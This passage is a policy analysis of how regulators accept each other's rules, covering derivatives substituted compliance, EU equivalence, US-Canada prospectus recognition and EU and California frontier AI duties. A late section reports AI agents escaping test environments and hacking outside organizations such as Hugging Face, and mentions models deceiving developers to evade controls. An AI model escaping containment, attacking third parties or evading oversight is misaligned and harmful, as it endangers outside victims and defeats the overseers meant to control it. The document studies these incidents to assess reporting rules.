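The proposal has serious problems, several of which Hadfield and Clark acknowledge. Developers may prefer a lenient regulator, so governments would have to watch for private regulators that lower their standards to win business. Hadfield and Clark warn against neglecting this work, citing the failures of credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis and of US aviation oversight before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

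They also admit that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing one kind of AI. Frontier AI is close to that. Part of the appeal is that a government could oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, but there are so few frontier developers that the government might have to oversee almost as many regulators as developers.

A more modest version would have the authorities accept the same outside evaluators and keep all their other powers. For example, a developer could avoid some duplicate testing by using an evaluator that both Illinois and the AI Office accept, and neither would have to judge the other's law.

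### The disputed questions

Supporters of recognition, of separate oversight and of common formats disagree on five main questions:

- **How close do the rules have to be?** Tafara and Peterson thought that regulators could compare two systems by their aims and main requirements. Pan doubted that anyone had a reliable way to do it. With a common format, regulators could avoid the question by applying their own thresholds to the same information.
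- **Can a document written for one authority serve another?** Common formats depend on this entirely. Recognition depends on it whenever a host accepts a foreign filing in place of its own. The documents must contain what the second authority needs, and may also have to reach the same readers.
- **Would the arrangement last?** A new government could abandon it, a court could strike it down, or the home regulator could fail at its job. Common formats are less exposed to these risks, because each authority would still have its own law and powers to fall back on.
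- **What would the host still be able to see and ask?** Supporters of separate oversight want it to keep the power to question developers directly. The Blueprint would have relied more on information from the home regulator, and regulators can withhold that.
- **Who has the legal power to agree?** The Commission needs a legal basis before it can treat a Californian filing as meeting a European duty, and a US state may face constitutional limits on making agreements with foreign governments. Designing a common form requires less authority, but an agency still needs permission to accept that form in place of its own.

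## How alike the rules must be: comparability tests for derivatives

Since 2013, US derivatives regulators have had to judge how closely foreign rules match their own. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency for futures and most swaps, publishes its comparisons rule by rule, so outsiders can check how much difference it accepted.

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on, say, an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Swap dealers, most of them large banks, sell these contracts to clients and trade them with each other.

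### Why one dealer answered to two regulators

Before 2008, banks mostly arranged swaps in private, and regulators had little idea who owed what to whom. The financial crisis showed that losses could cross borders when the US government had to rescue the insurer AIG, partly because of swaps sold through its London office. In 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries agreed in Pittsburgh to bring these markets under regulation, but each government wrote its own law. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, and the EU's main derivatives regulation, known as EMIR, entered into force in August 2012.

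Dodd-Frank applies to swaps business abroad that has a "direct and significant connection" with US commerce. A Paris bank that dealt heavily with Americans therefore had to register with the CFTC and follow its rules on compliance staff, risk management and records, although EU law already covered the same subjects. The agency's first draft of guidance on foreign dealers met resistance from its own commissioners. Chairman Gary Gensler apparently accepted substituted compliance to get the guidance through, according to *CFTC relaxes cross-border rules after commissioner backlash*, a 2012 report by the trade publication Risk.net.

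The idea of substituted compliance came from securities law. Howell Jackson discussed it in *A System of Selective Substitute Compliance* (2007), a response to Tafara and Peterson's Blueprint. The CFTC was later selective too, choosing which countries and which rules substituted compliance would cover.

In July 2013 the CFTC issued its final guidance and temporarily excused dealers in Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland from many of its rules while it studied those jurisdictions' rules. The trade association FIA (2014) explained that the CFTC chose these six because dealers there had already registered with it and faced both sets of rules. The relief was due to expire on 21 December, and the CFTC approved its determinations the day before.

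### How a determination works

The process starts with an application. The CFTC's *Comparability Determination for the European Union* (2013) answered a joint request from the European Commission and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which applied in May and sent corrections as late as November. A single company can also apply, as the bank UBS did for the CFTC's *Comparability Determination for Switzerland* (2013).

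The CFTC generally relies on the applicant's description of the foreign law, after giving the foreign regulator a chance to correct it. If the description is wrong, the determination may be invalid. This was a risk in Europe because some of the relevant rules were directives, which each member state had to write into its own law. The CFTC accepted the applicants' assurance that the states where dealers wanted to use substituted compliance had done this without important changes.

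The CFTC then sorts its own rules into groups. Entity-level requirements, such as the duty to appoint a chief compliance officer, apply to the whole firm. Transaction-level requirements, such as the duty to confirm a trade's terms, apply to individual trades. The agency states an objective for each rule. Its business continuity rule, for example, is meant to keep any disruption short and mild.

The CFTC then describes the American rule and its objective, lists the foreign provisions that the applicant considers a match, and decides whether they meet the objective. It considers how comprehensive the foreign rules are, what they aim to achieve, how well the foreign regulator checks compliance, and whether that regulator has the power to enforce them. The foreign rules don't have to be identical, but they must be in force. In a companion notice on transaction-level rules, the CFTC declined to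 consider the EU's rules on mandatory clearing and real-time public reporting of trades because none were in force.

A positive finding usually has conditions, and the CFTC keeps its powers to examine the dealer and enforce the law. The dealer must also be legally subject to the foreign rule, so it gets no credit for following one voluntarily. If an AI regulator copied this condition, a developer could not get credit for signing a voluntary code unless a binding law backed it.

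The CFTC also expects to sign a memorandum of understanding with the foreign regulator. Applicants must report significant changes in their law, and the CFTC can revise its findings at any time. The EU determination set no deadline for a review, unlike the SEC's 2008 arrangement with Australia.

### What the CFTC accepted in 2013

The table gives six of the comparisons from the EU determination on entity-level rules.

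| Subject | US rule | EU rule | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance officer | Appoint a qualified officer, who reports to the board or a senior officer and prepares an annual report for the CFTC | Appoint an expert, independent officer, who reports to senior management at least once a year | Comparable, but the firm must certify the annual report and send it to the CFTC |
| Risk management | Keep an independent risk unit, set limits and report exposures every quarter | Keep an independent risk function, set risk tolerance and report at least once a year | Comparable, but the quarterly reports remain due |
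| Position limits (caps on the size of a trading position) | Monitor trading for breaches, with an early warning system | Monitor compliance with legal obligations in general | Comparable, but the limits themselves still apply |
| Business continuity | Plan to resume operations within the next business day | Plan for "timely" resumption | Comparable |
| Risks from clearing | Run stress tests every week and test credit lines every year | Have effective procedures for managing risk | Comparable |
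| Records | Keep them for five years after a swap ends, open to US inspectors | Keep transaction data for at least five years, available to the home regulator | Comparable, but US inspectors keep their access |

The CFTC tolerated some large differences. The EU had no specific rule on monitoring position limits, so the agency accepted a general duty to check that the firm obeys the law. It also did not discuss when the EU's five-year record-keeping period began, although that could matter a great deal for a swap that runs for ten or twenty years.

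The CFTC's finding on clearing was its most generous. The American rule lists eight specific tasks, while the EU provisions are general. The Commission and ESMA stated that the EU provisions would require dealers to perform the same tasks, repeating the American list almost word for word. The CFTC acknowledged that the EU rules were less specific but accepted the statement, in effect relying on an interpretation that the text of EU law did not spell out.

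The CFTC was much stricter about information. All four exceptions in its EU determination concerned reports or records that US officials would see. A dealer could run its compliance department under European rules, but it had to send its annual and quarterly reports to the CFTC, normally in English, and open its records to US inspectors. The CFTC considered it irrelevant that the dealer already gave similar information to a European authority.

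According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CFTC Issues Cross-Border Substituted Compliance Determinations* (2014), all six jurisdictions passed the firm-level tests for position limit monitoring, supervision of staff, business continuity and conflicts of interest. They also passed the tests for compliance officers and risk management, subject to conditions. Only the EU and Japan received determinations on transaction-level rules.

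### By outcome or rule by rule

A regulator comparing foreign law with its own has to decide how much law to compare at once and how closely it must match. The CFTC compared one rule at a time, but for each rule it asked only whether the foreign law achieved the same purpose. The CFTC was therefore partly right to call its method "outcome-based", and Commissioner Scott O'Malia, who cast the only vote against the determinations, was partly right to call it a "narrow rule-by-rule approach". A fully outcomes-based assessment would test whether European risk management rules, taken together, made dealers about as safe as American ones did, even if one American rule had no European counterpart.

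O'Malia argued that this broke an understanding reached earlier in 2013, when an international group of derivatives regulators agreed to make flexible assessments by broad category. Yet when the CFTC assessed Japan's rules on contracts between dealers and their trading partners, it accepted the Japanese equivalents of seven provisions in one regulation and withheld a finding on two others. O'Malia also complained that the agency had approved foreign rules identical to its own and avoided those that needed careful analysis.

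Gensler and the two other commissioners in the majority replied that they had compared each foreign provision's intended outcome with their own objectives. They called the resulting determinations broad and said they had reached them by agreement with the foreign authorities.

The EU determination accepted general duties in place of specific ones, which contradicts O'Malia's charge that the CFTC approved only identical rules. His criticism that the work was unfinished was stronger, because the EU's system for reporting swap data was due to start on 12 February 2014 and dealers still did not know whether using it would satisfy the CFTC. He also objected that the agency was voting before it had signed the supervisory memoranda, and that commissioners had received the foreign regulators' comments only a few days before the vote.

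Comparing rules one at a time has a practical advantage that O'Malia did not mention. A regulator that finds two gaps can keep its own rules for those two and accept the foreign rules for the rest. If it judges a whole category at once, it must either reject the category because of the gaps or accept it despite them.

### The 2020 rule

DLA Piper's *CFTC final cross-border rule replaces cross-border guidance* (2020) describes the 2013 guidance as only a statement of CFTC policy. O'Malia had called it legally unsound. On 23 July 2020 the agency replaced the guidance with a binding rule. The rule created a formal process for comparability determinations, including a standard of review, according to Goodwin's *CFTC Approves Final Cross-Border Swaps Rule* (2020).

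The commissioners split 3 to 2 along party lines. Supporters said other major countries had adopted comparable rules since the crisis and deserved deference, according to the law firm Katten. *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Cross-Border Swap* argued that the CFTC should concentrate on foreign risks that were likely to come back to the United States and that no one else was responsible for.

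The two dissenting commissioners thought the rule conceded too much. Skadden's *CFTC Finalizes Cross-Border Swaps Rule* (2020) reports that Dan Berkovitz accused the majority of weakening the standards for substituted compliance, among other things. Rostin Behnam said the rule relied on "broad deference that opens a gaping hole" in federal regulation. Much of the dispute was about which foreign business the CFTC should regulate, but that question overlapped with comparability. The rule created a category of large foreign subsidiaries whose swaps posed a significant risk to their American parent companies, and a subsidiary could fall into it only if its home country lacked comparable capital and margin requirements. A finding of comparability could therefore determine whether some US rules applied at all.

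### Capital rules in 2024 and 2026

In 2013 the CFTC left out capital, the funds of its own that a firm must hold to absorb losses, because the agency had not yet finished its capital rules. In June 2024 it approved four orders on capital and financial reporting for certain nonbank dealers in Japan, Mexico, the United Kingdom and, within the EU, France and Germany. Nonbank here means that no US banking regulator already set the dealer's capital requirements.

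The orders impose detailed conditions even after a positive finding. According to RegAlert's summary, *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance for EU Nonbank Swap Dealer Capital* (2024), dealers must send the CFTC monthly and annual financial reports and promptly tell it about adverse events and significant changes in their home country's rules. Behnam, who had warned against broad deference in 2020, supported the orders as chairman. *Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on EU Substituted Compliance Order* (2024) says the EU order was consistent with international good practice on relying on foreign regulators. Deference with detailed conditions seems to have been easier to agree on than the broader rule of 2020.

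The orders were also narrow. The EU has two sets of capital rules, and the 2024 order covered only dealers under the regime based on the Capital Requirements Regulation. A French dealer regulated under the Investment Firms Regulation could not use the order, even though the CFTC's *Order Granting Conditional Substituted Compliance in Connection With Certain Capital and Financial* (2026) described that dealer's regime as similar. The dealer applied for its own determination in September 2024, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Grants Substituted Compliance for French Nonbank Swap Dealers*. It received one about twenty months later, in May 2026.

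That dealer had to notify the CFTC and wait for staff confirmation before relying on the new order, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Approves Capital Comparability Determination And Order For Certain Nonbank Swap Dealers* (2026). The CFTC gave it another 180 days to meet several conditions that imposed new duties.

Baker McKenzie's *CFTC Harmonizes Cross-Border Rules* (2025) describes the other recent change, which was more technical. CFTC staff granted relief that lets firms use the definitions from the 2020 rule across several sets of requirements. The relief spares dealers from classifying the same client in different ways, but does not change the comparability test.

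### The SEC's version

The SEC regulates security-based swaps, which are based on a single company's securities or a narrow index of securities. Its Rule 3a71-6 allows substituted compliance if the foreign requirements are comparable. To judge comparability, the SEC considers the scope and aims of those requirements, how effectively the foreign authority supervises firms, and how it uses its enforcement powers. The SEC must also have a memorandum of understanding with that authority. It issued its first order, for Germany, in December 2020, and orders for France and the United Kingdom in 2021.

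The SEC set out to compare groups of related requirements by their combined result. This sounds closer to what O'Malia wanted, but the orders still tie each group to conditions that name particular foreign provisions. Gibson Dunn's *The SEC’s Security-Based Swap “Substituted Compliance” Regime* (2025) warns that many of these conditions refer to one another, so a dealer that breaks one foreign rule may violate several American ones. A broader comparison can therefore expose the dealer to more liability than separate findings would.

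Dealers still use the system. The SEC's *Substituted Compliance Notices* lists five notices in 2025 from firms relying on its orders, and one in January 2026 from Morgan Stanley's European arm. Supervision has also become stricter. Gibson Dunn's *The SEC and Security-Based Swap Substituted Compliance* reported in August 2025 that SEC examiners were checking whether firms followed the orders, and that the agency had recently brought its first enforcement action of this kind.

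In June 2026 the SEC and the CFTC jointly asked for comments on how to define the two kinds of swap and on what they called "alternative compliance", but the request did not change any rules.

### How the European Commission assesses equivalence

The Commission also looks for equivalent results, but the legal test varies from one EU law to another. Under EMIR, it can find a foreign country's regime for clearing houses equivalent if three conditions hold. The country's rules must be binding and equivalent to the EU's, its authorities must supervise and enforce them effectively, and it must have an effective system for recognizing foreign clearing houses. The Commission decides alone, but the third condition requires it to consider how the other country treats European firms.

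Representatives of the member states vote on a draft decision. Once the Commission adopts it, ESMA signs a cooperation arrangement with the foreign regulator and decides whether to recognize each clearing house that applies. A recognized American clearing house can then serve EU clients by following American rules.

In practice, the Commission has less room for partial approval than the CFTC had in 2013. The CFTC could accept most of a country's regime and keep enforcing the few of its own rules that had no match. If the Commission refuses equivalence, ESMA cannot recognize any clearing house from that country. As a result, one disagreement over margin held up access for the entire American clearing industry from 2013 to 2016.

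### One day gross or two days net

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays one side if the other defaults. Its members are mostly large financial firms, which trade for themselves and for customers. The clearing house collects initial margin, a deposit large enough to cover likely losses while it closes out a defaulting member's positions.

For futures and similar exchange-traded contracts, US rules assumed that closing out a position would take one day, while EU rules assumed two. Prices can move further in two days, so the EU rules required a larger deposit, or margin, for the same position. But under US rules, the clearing house collected customer margin gross, meaning a deposit for every customer's position. EU rules allowed it to collect margin net, after offsetting one customer's bet that prices would rise against another's bet that they would fall.

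Suppose, for illustration, that a contract needs $1,000 of margin for a one-day period. If each day's price change is independent of the last, the likely loss grows with the square root of the period's length, so a two-day period needs about $1,414 ($1,000 × √2).

| Positions held through one clearing member | One-day gross | Two-day net |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A has 100 contracts that gain if prices rise, and customer B has 60 that gain if prices fall | 160 × $1,000 = $160,000 | 40 × $1,414 = $56,560 |
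| Both customers' contracts gain if prices rise (100 and 60) | 160 × $1,000 = $160,000 | 160 × $1,414 = $226,240 |
| The member has 100 contracts of its own | 100 × $1,000 = $100,000 | 100 × $1,414 = $141,400 |

The American method puts more money in the clearing house when customers' positions largely offset each other, while the European method puts in more when they all point the same way. The two methods require the same amount when the net position is about 71 percent of the gross position (1 ÷ √2). A member's own account has no separate customers whose positions could offset each other, so the European two-day standard always requires more for it.

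Neither system was plainly stricter, and the CFTC and the Commission both accepted that each was more demanding in some respects. The CFTC said in February 2016 that its analysis had found US rules typically left more margin at the clearing house for customer accounts. That conclusion suited the Americans, but it is plausible because a large clearing member usually has customers on both sides of the market. The European concern about members' own accounts was also sound.

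### The 2016 settlement

Both sides had reason to settle by early 2016. EU clearing requirements for certain interest rate contracts were due to begin that June, and European firms wanted to use American clearing houses to meet them. Recognition would also lower costs for European banks, which otherwise faced higher capital requirements on their exposure to those clearing houses.

The CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016) set out the deal on 10 February. American clearing houses that wanted recognition would have to collect two-day margin on members' own positions in exchange-traded derivatives, but could keep the one-day gross method for customers. In the illustration, an American clearing house would still collect $160,000 for the customers in the first row, while its margin for the member's own contracts would rise from $100,000 to $141,400.

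The deal also required margin models to limit procyclicality, the tendency to demand much larger deposits just as a crisis leaves firms short of cash. Clearing houses had to hold enough resources to survive the default of their two largest members. None of the conditions applied to US farm contracts traded and cleared within the United States, because those contracts mattered greatly to American farmers and had few links to the rest of the financial system.

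The EU moved toward the American method of setting customer margin. In December 2015, ESMA had proposed letting European clearing houses use one-day gross margin. Mondaq's *EU-US Agreement on Regulation of Central Counterparties* says the proposal was widely welcomed but its conditions were controversial. The clearing house would have to know who each client was, recalculate margin at least every hour, and collect the difference within another hour if the new figure passed certain thresholds.

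The European Commission and the CFTC each adopted a formal decision in March 2016. The Commission's decision covered US clearing houses that US authorities had designated as systemically important, and others that had opted into similar standards, according to Mondaq's *Authorities Adopt Determinations on Supervision of CCPs*. The CFTC let European clearing houses follow EU rules on financial resources, risk management, settlement and defaults, according to Shearman's *EU and US Authorities Adopt Determinations*.

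The Commission asked each American clearing house to confirm that its internal rules met the extra conditions, so the United States did not have to change its law. But a clearing house that wanted European recognition had to meet a standard its home regulator didn't impose.

The settlement also depended on measuring the difference. After examining the resources of actual clearing houses as well as the text of the rules, the regulators could see where each side collected more and trade concessions. AI regulators have no comparable unit for measuring how much protection a safety framework provides.

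CFTC Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo supported the agreement but said the "regulatory stalemate" should never have happened (*Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on European Union Determination*, 2016). A later statement on the CFTC website, apparently also by him, blamed both sides for insisting on a "line-by-line rule analysis" when they had promised to look at outcomes. The criticism is only partly fair, because the negotiators had to examine the details to discover that one method was stronger for customers and the other for members' own accounts. Still, the talks took more than three years, even though both sets of rules came from the same international principles.

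## A comparability test applied to EU and US frontier AI duties

The CFTC's method can now be tried on frontier AI because the duties on both sides are in writing. The detailed European text is the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. California's text is SB 53, available in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach, though CSIS lists several differences.

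A developer that meets the AI Act without following the Code would need a separate assessment. No authority has published a finding on these texts, so a regulator could dispute the judgments below.

### The duties side by side

| Subject | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 (with New York and Illinois where they differ) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models on the EU market with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the heavier duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million |
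| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, plus any other systemic risks the provider identifies | Help with the same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without human oversight, and evasion of control, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage |
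| Safety framework | Measurable risk tiers, criteria for acceptable risk, and forecasts of when models will reach the next tier | The company's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use |
| Model-level report | Full justification for release, with test results and sample outputs | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments |
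| Recipient | The AI Office; the public gets a summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk | The public, with redactions; a state office gets summaries of risks from internal use |
| Incidents | Several kinds of serious harm, including cybersecurity breaches; 2 to 15 days | Four kinds of critical incident; 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger (New York: 72 hours) |
| Outside evaluation | Mandatory, with exceptions | Disclosure of outside evaluators' role (Illinois: mandatory evaluation) |
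| Penalties | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

### Findings under both methods

The next table applies both the strict rule-by-rule test and the looser outcomes-based test in both directions. "Conditions" means substitution could work if the host added a limited requirement. A row fails if the missing part is too important or too large to add that way.

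| Subject | EU accepts SB 53, rule by rule | EU accepts SB 53, by outcome | California accepts the Code, rule by rule | California accepts the Code, by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Fail | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions |
| Risks covered | Fail | Conditions | Conditions | Pass |
| Safety framework | Fail | Conditions | Conditions | Pass |
| Model-level report | Fail | Fail | Conditions | Pass |
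| Recipient | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Incidents | Fail | Fail | Fail | Conditions |
| Outside evaluation | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Penalties | Fail | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions |

Substitution works better when California is the host, because the EU requires more on almost every subject. The strict method rejects every Californian rule, so it gives the Commission little help in deciding which gaps matter. The outcomes-based method is more useful because it separates gaps that a short supplement could fill from those that would prevent the AI Office from doing its job.

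**Coverage.** The Commission could limit its decision to large developers bound by California's law, as the CFTC gives credit only to dealers legally subject to the foreign rule. Other developers would keep filing in Brussels. The gap in coverage may also narrow, because the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would owe these duties, warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it or find other ways to focus on the frontier. California would need its own condition, since EU duties apply only to developers that sell in Europe.

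**Risks.** A Californian framework can omit harmful manipulation, so the Commission would need a supplement on it. California's high damage threshold creates another gap. A model that could help attackers shut down a power grid for a day, at a cost of $400 million and with few injuries, would not pose a catastrophic risk as California defines it, but the Code specifically lists attacks on critical infrastructure. In practice a developer would probably use the same cyber tests for both, so this row passes with conditions. Unlike California, the Code has no separate entry for a model that commits theft or extortion on its own, but a sound assessment of loss of control would cover it.

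**Safety framework.** Under the Code, a company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. California requires a company to describe how it uses risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy, but does not tell it when to refuse. A company could therefore write that its executives will consider the results and then decide. But California can penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework. The Commission could reasonably accept such a framework if the company added criteria for unacceptable risk.

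**Model-level report.** California's report falls too far short of the European one for a supplement to close the gap. The Code requires a provider to explain why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The provider must also include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. California asks large developers for summaries, which don't give an official enough detail to check the conclusions. California could readily accept the European report, which lacks only small items such as a way for the public to contact the developer.

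**Outside evaluation.** The Code requires evaluators who don't depend on the developer financially or otherwise. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already assessed as safe, and for providers that search early but find nobody qualified. California's legislators added an evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, according to CSIS. Illinois kept one, so the Commission might accept compliance with Illinois law on this subject if the evaluators were independent enough.

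The legal basis for the EU's outside testing requirement is also uncertain. Virkkunen called such testing an obligation under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), but CSIS notes that the Act's text does not mandate it. The explicit requirement is in the Code, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code could contest the obligation.

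**Penalties.** For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission could accept Californian rules only if it kept its own power to fine. California would likewise have to make a breach of the European standard a violation of state law.

### Who would lose access to the documents

The duties fail the recipient row in both directions, but a different recipient loses out in each. Signatories of the Code give the AI Office their complete framework within five business days of approving it. They normally send the model report by the time the model goes on sale, and may redact only what national security law requires. They publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

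Developers must publish both of the documents California requires "clearly and conspicuously". If they redact anything, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the removed information for five years.

If the Commission accepted the Californian documents, its officials would see only the redacted version published online. Companies have good reason to withhold from the public some details that a supervisor would reasonably want, such as how they stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. If California accepted the European filing, the AI Office would see everything, but Californians might see only a summary or nothing, making it harder for researchers and journalists to compare a company's conduct with its promises.

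California keeps some information from the public too. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

A developer could avoid both losses by writing one text, sending the full version to the AI Office and publishing a redacted one. Both regimes already allow this. The Code lets a provider submit its model report through a public link, and SB 53 accepts the required information as part of a larger document, such as the "system card" that many developers publish with a new model. But each host would still have to require that the document go to its own recipient, and could rely on the other side's rules only for the document's contents.

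### The Hugging Face breach as a test

In mid-July 2026, an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Boursorama. The breach reportedly fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to a Politico account cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

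The wording of SB 53 makes this plausible. Three of its four kinds of critical incident require physical or catastrophic harm:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a person dies or suffers injury
- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm

A break-in at a software platform that injures nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage meets none of these. The remaining kind of incident is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California could have tried to use this ground, but it would have had to show that the agent deceived OpenAI, because escaping alone isn't enough.

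The Code gives a provider five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, even if no one was injured. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

It is unclear how the Act applies to models that are still in testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. But according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official interprets the Act as not applying during testing, but applying once a model escapes and affects the EU market. No court has settled the matter. Even if the official is right, a similar breach that affected only American companies might not be reportable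 in either Brussels or California.

### What Brussels would have missed

If the Commission had agreed that a report to California would satisfy the EU duty, it would have had no right to a report, because California required none. It would have depended on what OpenAI chose to disclose and what journalists found out.

California's rules would have required much less information than the Code, even for a reportable incident. The state's form covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The Code's initial report also covers the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the provider's response. A provider must update this report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then has 60 days to submit a final version with an analysis of the causes.

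California might also be unable to share what it receives. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign regulators. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report, but the information in it will be anonymized and combined, so it would rarely help another authority investigate a particular breach.

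OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organizations during tests, briefed the Commission directly before the incidents became public, Commission officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was nonetheless investigating both companies. Constantin, citing Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily supplied were insufficient.

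On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number and location of incidents and the changes the companies had made since. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it also asked which models had caused the incidents. The questions also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk notes.

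Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This is only the Commission's account, since the companies' answers are not public. Still, if the Commission had to ask again after receiving reports under its own rules, it would be unwise to give up its power to question developers in exchange for California's less detailed reports.

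California could more easily rely on the European duty, and SB 53's provision for federal standards is a suitable model. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal rules on incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer can declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and breaking that rule then violates state law. This is effectively substituted compliance, but only for incident reporting.

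California does not insist on receiving the report. The CFTC conceded less in its 2013 determination for the EU, because it kept its right to reports and records. But California can probably get information from Washington more easily than from Brussels, so it would have reason to demand a copy of a report filed with the AI Office. It would also have to keep two duties that the Code doesn't match: the 24-hour warning of imminent danger and the duty to report certain kinds of deception by a model even when no harm follows.

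### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap that the breach had exposed by having SB 53 cover frontier models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

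The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law. A year earlier, the company had asked California to treat signatories of the EU's Code as compliant. Nathan Calvin, who has followed the company's dealings over the bill, welcomed the new proposal because policymakers often overlook the danger of models that aren't yet on sale. Others suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity, since warning about unreleased models also advertises how capable they are. Whatever the motive, the proposal deserves attention because it addresses a gap in the law.

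OpenAI's definition is broader than the European duty in one way, because it covers conduct that *could* compromise a third party, while under the Code companies provide data on near misses only as part of a report on an actual incident. It is also narrower, because it might not cover a model that knocked a company's service offline without exposing confidential information.

OpenAI made its request just before California's legislative session ended, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. If California did adopt them, the EU's outcome-based finding on incidents could move from "fail" to "conditions". The Commission would still have to insist on fuller reports, direct delivery to the AI Office and its own shorter deadline for cyber breaches.

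## Whether a foreign document can replace a domestic one: Canadian prospectuses and IFRS accounts

A regulator can keep its own disclosure requirement and let a foreign company meet it with a document written for another country. US securities law offers two examples. Since 1991, Canadian companies have been able to sell securities to Americans with a Canadian prospectus, the document that describes a company and its securities to buyers. Since 2008, the SEC has also accepted foreign companies' accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) without asking for figures under US accounting rules. The European Commission would be doing something similar if it accepted a safety framework that a developer had written for California.

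### How a Canadian prospectus reaches American investors

The SEC and Canada's provincial regulators designed the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System (MJDS) together. Its purpose is to reduce duplicative regulation, according to BCSC's *The Multijurisdictional Disclosure System* (1998), a policy of British Columbia's securities commission. The system covers ordinary securities offerings, rights offerings (in which existing shareholders can buy more shares), takeover bids and continuing reports.

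To use it for a general offering, a company must be Canadian and normally have reported to a Canadian regulator for at least twelve months. Outside investors must hold at least $75 million of its shares. The company must also be a foreign private issuer, the SEC's category for foreign companies whose ownership or business is not mainly American. Takeover bids have separate conditions, including limits on how much of the target Americans own.

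The company prepares its prospectus under Canadian rules and files it with its home regulator. It then adds some American legends and exhibits and files everything with the SEC inside an SEC form. Canadian officials do the substantive review. The SEC generally defers to them, according to *Leveraging the Multijurisdictional Disclosure System*, a guide by the Canadian law firm MLT Aikins. The SEC can still examine a filing if it has reason to think something is wrong, but a company doesn't usually have to answer comments from both regulators on the same prospectus.

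The SEC staff's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) explains that, after the offering, eligible companies can also meet their continuing American reporting duties with annual reports and other documents prepared largely under Canadian requirements.

American liability rules still apply. Investors can sue the company over a material misstatement in the registration document without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the securities (the underwriters) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. The SEC can also bring fraud cases. Following the Canadian disclosure form is no defense if the company made the rest misleading by leaving out a fact.

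That division of work would suit AI documents fairly well, since a host jurisdiction could accept the other's document with a short supplement and keep its own penalties for false statements. But the Canadian system also depends on a competent official reading the document before investors rely on it. California doesn't require an official to approve a safety framework before the developer publishes it.

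### Why traffic runs mostly south

The rules let companies from either country use the system, but Canadian companies use it far more than American ones. In *Opening Statement*, Breeden (1991) told the SEC, which he chaired, that both countries' companies could reach "a North American market, not simply our respective national markets". Canadian companies had more to gain because the American market is much larger. An American company can usually raise all the money it needs at home, and Canadian investors can buy its shares through a broker in New York.

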